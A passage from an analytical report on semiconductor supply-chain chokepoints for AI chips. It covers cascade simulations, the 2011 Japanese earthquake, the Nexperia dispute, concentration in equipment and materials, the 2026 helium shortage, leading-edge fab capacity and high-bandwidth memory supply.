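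In the main experiment, Rolf and colleagues ran the model 50,000 times, with between 1 and 100 randomly chosen firms failing at the start of each run. With up to five initial failures, the median cascade removed three further firms or fewer, but some groups of firms brought down as many as 99 others on average. With 100 initial failures, the median was 189 further firms. Most of these were not direct customers of the firms that failed first. The best-connected tenth of firms made up only 9 percent of the initial failures but 94 percent of the firms removed one step downstream. An accident at a small supplier can therefore reach a hub quickly, because hubs buy from so many firms.

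Rolf and colleagues found that the largest cascades started at suppliers with many customers and products that are hard to replace. Betweenness, which measures how often a firm lies on the shortest paths between other firms, added no information once the number of customers was known, because a failed supplier affects all its customers at once and not just those on a shortest path. They used the number of firms offering similar products, the customer's size and its dependence on the supplier to estimate the probability that a supplier's failure would bring down a given customer. If a supplier's failure brings down a customer with probability 0.3, and that customer's failure brings down one of its own customers with probability 0.2, the second customer's risk along this path is 0.06. The supplier's criticality score is the sum of these multiplied probabilities over all paths of up to three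 links.

In pairs of one failed and one surviving customer, the estimate gave the failed customer the higher risk 75 percent of the time. Without the information on substitutes, this fell to 48 percent, no better than chance. Rolf and colleagues tested the estimate on suppliers they had left out when fitting it, which rules out simple memorisation. The test is still as circular as the ranking of suppliers, because the simulation produced the failures, and real failures might follow other rules.

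The model also, oddly, lets firms fail while they still have stock. About nine in ten of the firms that fail do so in their first week of searching, mostly because no candidate supplier is left. In the photoresist example, A and B would close almost immediately despite their three months of stock.

### The 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 did most of their damage in four Japanese prefectures that produced 4.6 percent of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used the event to measure how losses spread, because a natural disaster strikes firms regardless of how their business is doing. Using a credit agency's records of the suppliers and customers of about half of Japan's firms, they compared firms closely linked to the disaster area through the supply network with more distantly linked ones.

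In the year after the disaster, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the affected area and 3.1 points lower for firms with a customer there. It was also 2.8 points lower for the first group's customers and 2.1 points lower for the second group's suppliers. Losses therefore spread upstream as well as downstream, which a model based only on missing inputs would not predict.

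Growth in the affected prefectures fell by 2.2 percentage points. Because they produced only 4.6% of national output, this directly lowered national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues fitted an economic model to the firms' data and estimated that national growth fell by 0.47 points in total. When they removed the links between firms inside and outside the area from the model, the loss fell to 0.21 points, so those links account for a little over half of the damage. This split depends on the model, whereas the sales comparisons come straight from the data.

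A 2019 simulation by Inoue and Todo, cited by Rolf and colleagues, gave a very different estimate, with indirect losses more than 100 times the direct ones. The two studies define direct loss differently, but part of the gap is probably because the simulation's rules prevented firms from finding new suppliers.

Rolf and colleagues also ran their own model with failures based on the shaking recorded in the 2011 earthquake. All five main Japanese carmakers failed in at least 94 percent of runs. The earthquake did halt production at every major Japanese carmaker, but this is weak support for the model because each of the five has between 294 and 484 suppliers in the affected region, so almost any method would predict disruption. Firms removed in the model never return, whereas the carmakers restarted at reduced volumes from mid-April, about five weeks after the earthquake.

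The Japanese study covers firms in every sector, so the customers' customers that lost sales may have had nothing to do with chips. A map limited to advanced chips and their direct suppliers would have included few of the links through which those losses spread.

### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

The pandemic chip shortage began mainly with a change in demand, so deleting a node is a poor way to represent it. Carmakers expected sales to collapse and cancelled most of their chip orders, while people working from home bought more electronics. Car sales then recovered faster than expected. Chinese technology firms had already been stockpiling ahead of American export bans, and fires in Japan, bad weather in Taiwan and the United States, and shipping delays reduced supply further. An OECD estimate cited by Haramboure and colleagues suggests that lost car production alone cut German GDP by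 1.5 percent in the first nine months of 2021.

Carmakers fared worse in the shortage than electronics firms, which account for about half of the chip industry's value added and so may have had more bargaining power. Electronics firms also tend to buy directly from chipmakers, while carmakers often buy through parts suppliers and did not see the shortage coming. Chipmakers prioritized their most profitable products, which were seldom the older chips used in cars.

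In the two-factory example, suppose A makes chips for servers and B makes cheaper ones for cars, and R can deliver only half of its usual photoresist. If R treats both factories equally, each runs at half speed. If R serves A first, A runs normally and B closes. World output falls by half either way, but in the second case carmakers bear the whole loss.

A map of only advanced chips would have left out the older chips that were scarcest, so the industries that lost the most could not have used it to anticipate the shortage. Demand for advanced chips can also cause shortages of simple ones. In November 2026, CNA's *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain* reported that foundries and packaging firms were moving capacity from car and industrial chips to products for AI data centres. Anyone who treats AI accelerators as a separate supply chain will miss this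 competition for capacity.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that sell for one or two cents each. It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and before the dispute it packaged about 70 percent of its chips in China. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act because of serious concerns about the company stemming from its chief executive's alleged actions, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). A Dutch court removed the chief executive from power the next day, according to Industriemagazin's *Nexperia-Konflikt*. On 4 October, China banned exports of the chips that Nexperia finished there.

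Carmakers soon ran short of chips. The Independent reported that Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and adjusted production at its other North American plants. In November, Honda built 53,646 vehicles in North America, 39 percent of its output a year earlier. The company did not give a cause with the monthly figures, but WardsAuto reported that its chief financial officer had told investors the shortage would cut North American output by 110,000 vehicles in the financial year.

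Nexperia's chips could be replaced, but the replacements needed approval. A French parts maker called the chips "easily substitutable" in Legit.ng's *Nexperia, the new crisis looming for Europe's carmakers*, which carries an AFP report. Another, Valeo, had found alternatives for 95 percent of the volume it bought, but its customers had not yet approved them. Replacement chips must also meet automotive standards, and carmakers must qualify the parts that contain them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia fallout threatens automobile production as Japanese carmakers warn of supply disruptions*. Volkswagen bought nothing from Nexperia directly but was exposed through its suppliers.

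Most of the techniques would have missed this danger. In an input-output table, a component worth a cent has almost no weight. A trade network of countries would not single out one packaging plant. The car-industry simulation covers the right kind of firm, but it matches products by name, so it would have treated many other diode makers as alternative suppliers. A map of individual plants that recorded customer approvals and where each chip is packaged would have done better.

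ETO's dataset omits these chips because it covers only advanced logic, but AI server boards also need transistors and voltage regulators. The dispute shows that a country without leading-edge factories can hold a chokepoint in simple chips. ETO's headquarters rule would class Nexperia as Chinese because of Wingtech, but the Dutch government had authority over the company and China had authority over most of the packaging.

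### Where simulations break

A simulation cannot trace a disruption through supply links that are missing from its data. In the car-industry data, 44,244 of the roughly 77,000 firms had no recorded supplier or customer, so in the simulation their failure could not affect any other firm. The data also contain little information about suppliers beyond the first tier, where shared suppliers are most likely to be hidden. To test their method for filling in missing products, Rolf and colleagues hid the known products and guessed them. The typical real product had 147 possible replacement suppliers, while the typical guess had 623. Their main results therefore probably understate how scarce substitutes are, though the known products come almost entirely from direct sales to carmakers and may not be typical.

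Estimates of how easily firms can replace an input depend on the period measured. Carvalho and colleagues estimated from the 2011 earthquake that Japanese firms could, to a limited extent, replace one supplier's input with another's over a year. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar found that after the same earthquake, American affiliates of Japanese companies could barely replace imported parts with domestic ones, and their output fell sharply within months. Applying the annual estimate to the first eight weeks of a stoppage would therefore underestimate the loss.

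Product names are an even looser guide. When a carmaker bought the same part for the same model from two suppliers, Rolf and colleagues' rule classed the second as a possible substitute for the first in 86 percent of cases. The rule therefore usually identifies real alternatives, but Valeo's experience shows that a firm can find an alternative and still be unable to use it.

Rationing is equally hard to predict. Suppliers in the model serve existing customers first and then favour large newcomers, but chipmakers in 2021 favoured profitable products, and governments can intervene. Analysts can run several allocation rules and report who loses under each, which is more honest than relying on one rule.

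Firms and governments also change their behaviour during a crisis, often in ways the model leaves out. China eased its ban within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November 2025. Some customers bought unfinished wafers in Hamburg, shipped them to China themselves and had Nexperia's Chinese arm package them, according to Industriemagazin's *Nexperia-Krise*. A model in which customers can only look for a new supplier would not include this route.

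Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese arm stopped supplying each other, and each began to replace what the other had supplied. The Dutch side is spending about 300 million euros on packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reported that the Chinese arm started trial production on wafers from Chinese manufacturers in the summer of 2026 and expected an entirely domestic supply chain for its main products by the end of the year. In July, IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026) reported that the Dutch side expected to resolve its main supply problems by the end of 2026. But in November its interim chief executive told Reuters that the company was "totally oversubscribed", partly because competitors had moved capacity to other products.

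## Design software, manufacturing equipment and materials

How soon the loss of a supplier affects a chip factory depends on what the supplier sells. Stocks of gases and photoresist run out within weeks or months. A lithography machine lasts for years, so a factory that could not buy another would keep making chips, but it could not expand and would eventually run short of spare parts. In the earlier formula for lost production, installed machines therefore work like a very large stock. If a chip designer lost its software licence, chips already in production would be unaffected, but the designer might be unable to finish the next one. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how soon the loss of each input would cause harm and how long it would take to replace.

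### Design software and licensed designs

Akimitsu reports that the three largest vendors of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which is used to lay out and check chips, held 74 percent of the market in 2025, with an HHI of 2,030. Shares of 31, 30 and 13 percent, for example, would fit these figures, which rule out any vendor being close to a majority. Lin's article for ETO, *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, uses data from about 2021 and puts the American share of the market at 96 percent. This probably includes Siemens EDA, which was the American firm Mentor Graphics until the German company Siemens bought it in 2017. The 96 percent figure is more relevant to the risk of an American export ban, since much of Siemens EDA's work still takes place in the United States, while each vendor's own share is more relevant to the risk of that vendor going bankrupt.

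Chip designers cannot quickly switch among the three vendors. Foundries certify particular tools for each new process, and a design team spends years building its own scripts around one vendor's product. Switching mid-project would probably set a team back many months. A new vendor would need years of development and the foundries' cooperation to offer a full set of tools for the most advanced processes. But dominance in software has not kept other countries out of chip design. Lin notes that China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all have meaningful shares of the market for logic design, and that software is easier to transfer than machinery.

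The market for core IP, the ready-made circuitry that designers license, is also concentrated. Lin attributes 52 percent of it to American firms and 43 percent to Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner. Nvidia designs the computing cores of its GPUs itself but bases the general-purpose processors that accompany them on Arm's architecture. Nvidia could move those processors to RISC-V, an open standard that requires no licence, but redesigning them and adapting the software that runs on them would take years.

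Design software and core IP can also come from the same supplier. ETO's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* describes Synopsys as a critical supplier of both. A map that lists them as separate inputs may therefore understate a designer's risk, because one dispute with Synopsys could cut off the designer's access to both.

### Lithography machines and their parts

ASML's EUV lithography machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin, which turn into plasma and give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. Neither has a competitor ready to take over, so a fire at a key factory of either company would stop ASML's deliveries, just as a fire at ASML's own plant in the Netherlands would. Chipmakers could still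 use the machines they already had.

ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long it would take to develop a replacement. ASML was already a leading lithography company when it delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in volume production around 2019. A newcomer might need less than 13 years because it would know that the approach works, but it would also have to find or create suppliers comparable to Zeiss and Trumpf.

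The nearest substitute is the ArF immersion scanner, an older machine that uses deep ultraviolet light. By Lin's figures, ASML makes 91 percent of these and the Japanese company Nikon makes the rest. The Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly used such equipment to make seven-nanometre chips. To print features that fine with these machines, a factory has to expose some layers several times, which raises costs and tends to spoil more chips. Having Nikon as a second supplier helps buyers less than it would in EUV, because the two companies' machines are not interchangeable on a running production line.

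### Less famous machines

Akimitsu puts the five largest makers of fabrication equipment at 70 percent of the market. That total hides several types of machine for which one or two firms have nearly all the sales. Lin's figures, again from about 2021, include these:

| Machine | What it does | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist-processing track | Coats wafers with photoresist and develops it | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% |
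| Electron-beam writer | Draws patterns directly, including those on photomasks | JEOL and NuFlare (Japan) | 91% |
| Electrochemical coater | Plates metal wiring onto the wafer | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | 100% |
| Rapid thermal processor | Heats the wafer briefly to change its films | Applied Materials, Mattson and Veeco (US) | 90% |
| Dielectric etcher | Carves insulating layers | Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam Research (US) | 60%; 36% |
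| Wafer bonder | Aligns and joins wafers | EV Group (Austria); SUSS MicroTec (Germany) | 83%; 13% |

Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Lin names the United States as the main supplier but gives no percentage.

A country can make most of the world's supply of a machine without creating a chokepoint. Japan makes 88 percent of wafer handlers, which move wafers between steps, but ETO rates them as relatively simple. The United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them, and Lin suggests that those countries could increase production if they had to. Production of rapid thermal processors is similarly concentrated, but they are harder to do without because factories need them at several stages.

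Wafer bonders are easy to overlook because they fall outside the best-known stages of chipmaking. High-bandwidth memory depends on them because memory makers use them to hold wafers steady while grinding the wafers thin enough to stack. EV Group's share alone gives the wafer bonder market an HHI of about 6,900, and the next-largest maker is in a neighbouring country. Lin recommends that policymakers re-examine these tools.

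Factories find it hard to switch machines mainly because of the work they have put into using their current ones. Engineers develop a recipe for each step, with its own temperatures, gas flows and timings, and a different make of machine needs a new recipe and new tests on every product. If a second maker already supplies the industry, as in dielectric etching, the delay comes mainly from that maker's order backlog and months of testing. Two American firms make all the electrochemical coaters, so a factory cut off from both would have to wait for someone else to develop a new machine.

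### Wafers, chemicals and gases

Five firms supply about 90 percent of silicon wafers, according to Akimitsu: Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. Losing one would disrupt supply, but the others could replace some of its output once customers had approved their wafers. China makes 87 percent of the world's silicon metal. Between the metal and the wafer, chemical companies purify silicon metal into the polysilicon that wafer makers melt. Neither figure covers this industry, so a chokepoint map needs to include it separately.

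Japan also dominates photoresist, especially the EUV grades. By Lin's count, it supplies 53 percent of advanced photomasks, the United States 40 percent and Taiwan 7 percent. Photoresist spoils after some months in storage, so chipmakers can't rely on large reserves. They also work with suppliers to adjust it to their own processes, so a rival product with the same specification may still need a long qualification.

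South Korea buys hydrogen bromide, a gas chipmakers use to etch silicon, from Japan and the United States. But Japan gets 72.5 percent of its raw bromine from Israel, according to IntelliNews' *South Korean industry faces crisis over critical material shortages*, and Israel and Jordan together control over 70 percent of the world's liquid bromine production. A war in the Middle East could therefore disrupt South Korean memory chip production by reducing Japan's bromine supply.

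Producers separate neon, krypton and xenon from ordinary air, so geology doesn't determine where they are made, but production is still concentrated. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, estimates that the United States made 1.5 million of the world's roughly 110 million litres of krypton in 2025. It relied on imports for 93 percent of its krypton, 98 percent of its xenon and 52 percent of its neon, up from 33 percent in 2021. Chipmaking accounted for about two-thirds of American krypton use. The war in Ukraine still limits supplies from Russia and Ukraine. Companies are building new separation plants, but mostly in Asia.

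Suppliers of other gases and chemicals often build plants beside their customers. Rhodes (2026) reports in *AI chip demand powers third-quarter growth at chemical, industrial gas makers* that Linde committed $1 billion to supply a chip plant in Arizona, and that Solvay will double the capacity of its ultra-pure hydrogen peroxide plant in the Taiwanese science park where TSMC is expanding. Building nearby protects the customer from shipping delays, but it also means one earthquake could close both plants.

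In the opinion essay *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*, Powell (2026) argues that China could unintentionally restrict the supply of some of these materials, because its growing chip factories will use more of the fluorine gases and tungsten hexafluoride that it now exports. This is plausible, but judging how close such a shortage is would require data on export volumes and market shares.

### Mining and refining

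Mines have to be where the ore is, but refineries can be almost anywhere ships can reach, so refining can concentrate in one country even when many countries have ore. Cobalt is an extreme case. Akimitsu's figures give the Democratic Republic of the Congo half of the world's reserves and 73 percent of mining, while China has 1.3 percent of reserves but 79 percent of refining. For copper, graphite and rare earths too, concentration is lowest in reserves, higher in mining and highest in refining. Reserves are ore that companies could extract profitably at current prices, so they grow when prices rise.

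There are no dedicated gallium mines. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium on average, so producing one tonne of gallium requires at least 20,000 tonnes of bauxite, too much to mine for the gallium alone. Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite in caustic soda to extract the aluminium compound, and some gallium dissolves with it. Refineries need an extra recovery unit to collect this gallium, which is otherwise lost.

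China installed gallium recovery units on a large scale, and production elsewhere almost stopped. *Gallium*, another USGS summary (Schnebele, 2026), reports that primary production ended in Kazakhstan in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Akimitsu attributes these closures to cheaper Chinese supplies, and notes that Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of its gallium.

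Akimitsu concludes from such comparisons that the concentration is "built, not found", and that governments can therefore change it. In Akimitsu's account, private companies haven't done so because a new refinery needs both a supply of ore and committed buyers before anyone will finance it. The dominant producer can also cut prices until the newcomer fails, and has learned through long experience how to produce more cheaply.

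A Greek project gives some idea of what rebuilding takes. In January 2025, the metals company METLEN approved a €295 million investment that includes capacity for 50 tonnes of gallium a year at its alumina refinery. Mining Weekly's *Metlen confirms it will build first-ever industrial gallium plant in Greece* puts the start of gallium production in 2027 and full output in 2028. That is about three years from decision to full production at a site that already refines alumina, so a plant built from scratch would take longer. The investment also covers bauxite mining and a large expansion of alumina output, so the gallium unit must cost much less than €295 million.

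The Greek plant's planned output of 50 tonnes a year is more than twice what the United States reported consuming in 2025, but only about 6 percent of world production. Its profitability depends heavily on the price of gallium. Greek Reporter's *Greece's METLEN Hits Major Gallium Production Milestone* (2026) gives a price of about $1,750 a kilogram in January 2026, at which 50 tonnes would bring in $87.5 million. The same output would bring in $29 million at the average price of American imports in 2025, $580, and about $14 million at the 2021 average of $277. Schnebele estimates that China could produce 700 tonnes a year more than it does, 14 times the Greek plant's planned output, so Chinese producers could push the price down again. METLEN already has public support from the EIB, the European Union's investment bank.

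Schnebele also estimates that Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine together have 100 tonnes of idle annual capacity. This supports Akimitsu's case, because production there is not limited by ore or, on paper, by equipment. But some of the idle plants stopped a decade ago and might need new machinery and staff to restart.

Akimitsu's argument is weaker for other minerals. China holds 52 percent of rare-earth reserves, so its position there is partly geological. A new mine can take more than ten years to open after the ore is found, and four or five years to build even at a known deposit. Akimitsu adds that the refinery takes even longer to build, but gives no figure. Graphite supply is concentrated even though geology doesn't limit it. Manufacturers can make graphite from petroleum coke, but the process needs cheap electricity, and China's share of battery-grade synthetic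 graphite is 91 to 94 percent, compared with 78 percent of mined graphite.

### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

Helium is also a by-product. Gas companies extract it from natural gas, which typically contains 0.3 to 0.5 percent helium according to Technical Review Middle East, so output depends mainly on how much gas they process. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, carry other gases and find leaks. Between 40 and 50 percent of the machines in a factory need it, the president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor told CBS News in *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Neon could replace helium for some uses, but might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

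Goodin estimates that the world produced 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, of which the United States produced 81 million and Qatar 63 million. The country shares give an HHI of about 3,050, well below the scores for gallium or rare-earth processing, so a shortlist based on HHI would have ranked helium low.

Imports into the main chipmaking countries were much more concentrated. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to trade figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88 percent that year, up from 46 percent four years earlier. IIR News Intelligence's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts* puts the Gulf states' share of Taiwan's helium at 69 percent in 2024. Hsiao's figure covers rare gases as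 a group and a later year, which may explain the gap. Tom's Hardware and Hsiao disagree about which country looks most exposed, and the answer depends on the figure used.

In February 2026, the war between Iran and the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium. In March, Iranian strikes damaged Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that produces it. The state company QatarEnergy estimated that the damage would cut its helium output by 14 percent and that repairs to its gas-liquefaction units would take three to five years, according to Reuters' *Iran Attack Wipes Out 17% of Qatar's LNG Capacity* (2026). The cut in helium output equals less than 5 percent of world supply. The strait's closure held back about a third of world supply, but shipments could resume long before the repairs are finished. About 200 specialised containers were reportedly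 stuck near the strait, and liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days before it warms and escapes.

Estimates of chipmakers' helium stocks varied widely. A supplier quoted by Deccan Herald in March said Samsung and SK hynix had four to six months' worth, while a helium consultant cited by Tom's Hardware said chipmakers could store about six weeks' worth. In April, Oxford Economics saw no immediate threat to production (*Chip sector has enough helium, for now*, 2026). In June, Kara wrote that East Asian factories had almost used up buffers of 60 to 90 days and would have to ration helium within three months, favouring their most profitable AI products (*Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, 2026).

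Production held up through the summer. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, reported at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. SEMI (2026) counted 13.4 percent more silicon wafers shipped worldwide in the third quarter than a year earlier. Shipments measure the wafers chipmakers bought, not those they finished, but factories short of helium would be unlikely to have bought so many. In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant shutting down.

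The formula for lost production indicates how much helium the South Korean factories must have replaced or saved. If they lost 65 percent of their supply for the 36 weeks from late February to early November and replaced none of it, they would have lost about 6 weeks of output with four months of stock and about 17 weeks with six weeks of stock. Six months of stock would have covered the gap. To avoid any loss, they would have had to replace or save about 18 percent of normal use with four months of stock and 48 percent with six weeks. The import figures showed where the helium came from but did not identify other possible suppliers.

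Stored helium and other buyers going without did much to protect chipmakers from the shortage. Linde, an industrial gas company, had opened a cavern in Texas in July 2025 that can hold nearly half a year of world demand, according to Fortune (2026), though it may not have been full. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, quote a Moody's analyst as saying that chip companies' margins let them outbid nearly all other users. Spot prices had tripled by October, but GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the shortage to reduce its margin by only about half a percentage point each quarter.

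Recycling also reduced how much helium some factories had to buy. Hutcheson (2026) reports in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. A factory that recovers 80 percent needs to buy only a fifth of what it uses, so the same tank lasts five times as long. Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip production or sales after ten weeks.

Smaller users bore more of the shortage. A University of Chicago laboratory told CBS News that its supplier had offered half the previous year's volume, so the laboratory had to choose which magnets to keep cold. One of Polar's three suppliers also rationed its deliveries. Kara correctly expected rationing, but the gas suppliers imposed it on their customers, and the largest chipmakers seem to have avoided the worst of it.

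American helium exports rose by 70 percent after the war began, according to CBS News. Sustained for a year, that rise would add about 27 million cubic metres to the 38 million that the United States exported in 2025. The added amount is less than half of what Qatar produced, so stocks, recycling and reduced use elsewhere had to make up the rest. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported that by mid-July the three chipmaking countries were buying more of their helium and other noble gases from the United States than from anywhere else. China temporarily banned helium exports the same month. The South Korean government said the ban would not matter because South Korea bought so little helium from China.

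If Qatar's output is removed and other countries' output stays the same, the HHI for helium production rises from about 3,050 to about 4,400. CBS News reports that most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, and Marketplace puts the state's share of world supply at 20 percent. While the strait remains closed, an accident in Wyoming could remove up to about 30 percent of the helium still reaching the market.

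## Fabrication, memory, packaging and test

A chipmaker that has every machine and chemical it needs can still produce mostly scrap. Firms need years of practice to make working processor dies, stack memory chips, join the processors and memory in one package, and find faults. Few firms have this experience, and even well-funded ones gain it slowly.

### Why few firms make leading-edge logic

Every finished wafer carries some dies that do not work, and the yield is the share that do. In the simplest model, fatal faults land on the wafer at random, and the yield is

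Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the average number of faults per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. At 0.1 faults per square centimetre, a phone processor of one square centimetre yields 90 percent, and an AI die of eight square centimetres yields 45 percent. If the fault rate doubles, the phone processor still yields 82 percent, but the AI die yields only 20 percent. A foundry that is good enough for phones may therefore be unable to make accelerators at a tolerable price. Designers soften the effect by building in spare cores and switching off faulty ones. The research group Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced dies at 50 to 85 percent, with larger dies at the lower end.

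Engineers reduce the fault rate by studying the dies that failed, so the foundry with the most orders learns fastest, and its better yields then attract more orders. A newcomer has to learn the same things by making wafers it cannot sell.

It also has to pay for the plant. In July 2026, TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent of it for advanced processes (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the call that developing a process and product, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years. Customers spend part of that time fitting their designs to one foundry's process and trying them out on test chips, and Wei said that changing foundry is not simple.

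Wei was answering a question about competitors and had good reason to stress the difficulty of catching up, but neither Samsung, with its enormous profits from memory, nor Intel, with strong support from the US government, has done so. Mint's December 2026 report *‘No more wafers’* names them as the only other companies at the leading edge and puts TSMC's share above 90 percent.

### Where the leading-edge plants are

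Handel Jones, who runs the consultancy International Business Strategies, estimates that TSMC makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan and can make about 30,000 in Arizona. The figures come from 聯合新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting. Epoch AI separately reached a similar figure of about 325,000 wafers a month for the last quarter of 2025 by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices.

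| Place | Late 2026 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (TSMC) | 250,000–300,000 advanced wafers a month, including 2 nm | More 3 nm plants in early 2027 and early 2028 |
| Arizona (TSMC) | About 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nm | 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027 |
| South Korea (Samsung) | 4 nm for large American AI customers; 2 nm production planned for the second half of 2026 | Growth in 2 nm orders |
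| Japan (TSMC) | No leading-edge production | 3 nm in 2028 |

The dates for TSMC's plants come from its October investor call, which 张 reported in *台积电法说会*. The Samsung entries come from CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). TSMC has also begun work on a fifth plant in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third will not start receiving machines until September 2027.

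TSMC's Arizona plants will lag behind its plants in Taiwan for some time. TSMC expects to be making 1.6 nm chips in Taiwan by the time its 3 nm plant in Arizona opens. Taiwanese rules also require TSMC's overseas plants to run processes at least one generation older than those in Taiwan.

The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips at more than 90 percent. That matches TSMC's share when production is counted by where a company is headquartered. If Arizona supplies about a tenth of TSMC's advanced wafers, as Jones's figures imply, the share made in Taiwan is closer to 80 percent. The newest accelerators use processes at 3 nm and below, which TSMC still runs only in Taiwan.

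*The chip landscape*, the December 2025 OECD paper that compared commercial fab databases, makes the United States look stronger. The OECD found capacity for 1.55 million advanced logic wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. These figures are in 8-inch equivalents. Jones counts 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the comparable figures are about 690,000 for Taiwan and 370,000 for the United States. Most of the difference probably comes from the OECD's definition of advanced, which covers anything below 20 nm, while current accelerators use 5 nm and finer. Much of the American capacity must belong to Intel, which mainly makes its own processors.

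The OECD also measures how many wafers a plant can start, regardless of how many good dies come out, so two plants of the same size count equally even if one yields 80 percent and the other 30. This leaves out yield, the main reason customers prefer TSMC for accelerators.

Its findings on whether plants can substitute for one another are firmer. Of the 48 plants in its database that can make advanced logic, 96 percent make nothing else, and more than 88 percent of the 79 plants for ordinary memory make only memory. A power-chip factory cannot help relieve an accelerator shortage. Planned plants would add 0.62 million advanced wafers a month in the United States and 0.47 million in Taiwan, in 8-inch equivalents. These figures date from September 2025, before TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona.

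### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because thousands of tiny vertical wires must connect the dies in each stack, and one bad die can ruin the whole stack. Its three suppliers also need each accelerator designer to approve their stacks, and Samsung took well over a year to win Nvidia's approval for one version.

New generations of memory make the shortage worse. Samsung's head of memory sales, Jaejoong Kim, said in October that the coming HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies and more metal layers, according to CNews. If a die grows by 20 percent, a wafer carries about 17 percent fewer of them, so a plant at full capacity makes fewer stacks. Memory makers have responded by moving lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which has raised prices for phones and laptops. A map of total DRAM capacity would not show how much of it can make HBM, and the OECD database does not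 separate the two.

All three suppliers have sold most of what they will make:

| Supplier | Commitments reported in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| SK hynix | DRAM and HBM practically sold out until 2029; demand for HBM about twice supply |
| Samsung | All HBM4 for 2027 sold; long-term contracts cover 60 to 70 percent of capacity |
| Micron | Over 75 percent of planned output for fiscal 2027 committed |

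The Micron figure comes from The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*, and the other two come from CNews. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* gives a milder account of SK hynix, with long-term agreements covering more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Both accounts can be true if customers have taken the rest of that capacity on shorter terms.

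SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). One of its new plants, costing $13 billion, will not start operating before then. Micron has 26 long-term customer agreements, some running to 2031. A cloud company with a five-year contract can plan around the shortage, but a chip designer without one may be unable to buy memory at a reasonable price, even though the market has three suppliers.

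Buyers' orders probably exaggerate the gap between demand and supply. Wei said in July that customers all give TSMC honest forecasts but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive expects to win. Memory makers hear from the same customers, so SK hynix's estimate that demand is twice supply may count some accelerators more than once.

### Advanced packaging

A failure during CoWoS packaging destroys logic and memory that together cost far more than the packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent $7.0 billion on logic, $31.5 billion on HBM and $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025.

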